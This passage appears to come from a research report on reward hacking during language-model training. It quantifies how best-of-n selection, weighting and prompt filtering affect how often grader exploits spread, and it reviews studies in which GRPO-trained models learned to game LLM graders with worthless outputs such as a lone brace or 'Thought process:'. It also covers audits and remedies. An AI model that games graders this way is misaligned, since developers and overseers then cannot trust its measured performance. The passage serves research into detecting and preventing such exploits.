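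### How strongly each round selects

Choosing the number of responses per prompt, *n*, can favour correct solutions over exploits only when exploits start out much rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and finds an exploit in 0.01%. The reward model ranks the exploit highest, then correct solutions, then failures. One exact round of distilled best-of-*n* gives these results.

| *n* | Correct | Exploit |
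|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 14.8% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 47.1% | 0.64% |
| 256 | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 adds almost no correct solutions but nearly quadruples the number of exploits. If exploits were more common than correct solutions, no value of *n* would help.

These figures are derived, but experiments support both sides of the trade-off. In Deng and colleagues' GRPO runs, drawing more responses per problem could make gaming start sooner. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration from 96 responses per question to four, training took more rounds and accuracy fell by a few points, but the total number of samples was much smaller.

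A larger β makes exponential weights less extreme, and capping the weights has a similar effect. In the earlier example, one exact round with β = 0.1 raised the share of accepted responses from 0.1% to 95.7%. With weights capped at 20, the calculated share after that round is only about 2%. The calculation is the same whether the accepted responses are correct or exploits, so a cap that protects against a rare exploit also gives up most of the gain from a rare correct solution.

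Xiong and colleagues tested a different kind of clipping, the limit that PPO places on probability ratios. RAFT did worse than its plain version when they added the ratios without the limit, and better when they added both. So limiting each step can improve learning, but they used an accurate grader and didn't measure exploits.

### Dropping prompts with very low acceptance

The most direct evidence for removing hard prompts comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which used language models as graders. These graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu, Zhao and Qin included 14 such patterns in a short supervised stage, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, but in none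 of 12 runs on problems it solved five to seven times.

Under GRPO, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. In the first few updates, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. At those rates, an exact filter would make accepted exploits four to five times as likely on hard problems and about 1.6 times as likely on easy ones. The effect on exploits was measured for GRPO but only calculated for filtering. The two problem sets also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

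Studies disagree about how much useful learning is lost. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that hard problems provide most of the benefit of GRPO. But in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more when training left out the two hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. It scored 29.0% on the second-hardest level, compared with 24.9% after training on all five. Training on a random subset of the same size worked even less well than training on the full set, so the shorter training didn't cause the improvement.

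Chaudhry's results fall between these. GRPO on easy prompts alone raised accuracy on hard test problems from 29.0% to 40.7%, about 40% of the gain from mixed prompts. A low acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the few accepted responses are exploits, so a fixed threshold would discard prompts for which correct solutions are rare as well.

Reordering prompts may preserve more useful learning than dropping them. Deng and colleagues chose problem orders that delayed gaming. Before gaming took over, these orders also raised the rate of correct, exploit-free solutions by 4.7% relative to the other orders. But to find them, the researchers needed earlier runs in which a detector had labelled the exploits.

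### Auditing the grader and the kept samples

Before training, developers can estimate how often the policy writes a known exploit and how often the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates for each exploit. In all 12 of their main runs where gaming took hold, the exploit with the highest product took hold first. The exploit that the grader accepted most often was first in only six of those runs. Measuring how often the policy wrote each exploit took 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as one training run.

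For filtered fine-tuning, the expected number of times an exploit appears in the kept data is its frequency times its pass rate times the number of samples. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses and passes half the time would appear about 10 times in the data kept from 19,200 samples. This check covers only exploits developers already know to look for, and fixing one of them may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over in each of two runs, another took over only 10 or 20 updates later than the first had.

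Developers can find exploits that nobody anticipated by reading the kept responses, but their chances depend on which ones they read. If a tenth of the 595 responses kept from Chaudhry's hard prompts had been exploits, a random 300 of all 7,961 kept responses would contain about two of them on average, and none about 10% of the time. A random 300 of the hard-prompt responses would contain about 30, and developers could feasibly read all 595.

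Removing exploits needn't reduce learning, as long as reviewers can recognize them and don't discard unusual correct solutions. Of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tried, cleaning the supervised data worked best. They also tried containing exploits instead of removing them, by adding an instruction about the loophole to the training prompts. Two Qwen models then gamed the grader almost every time during training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the instruction.
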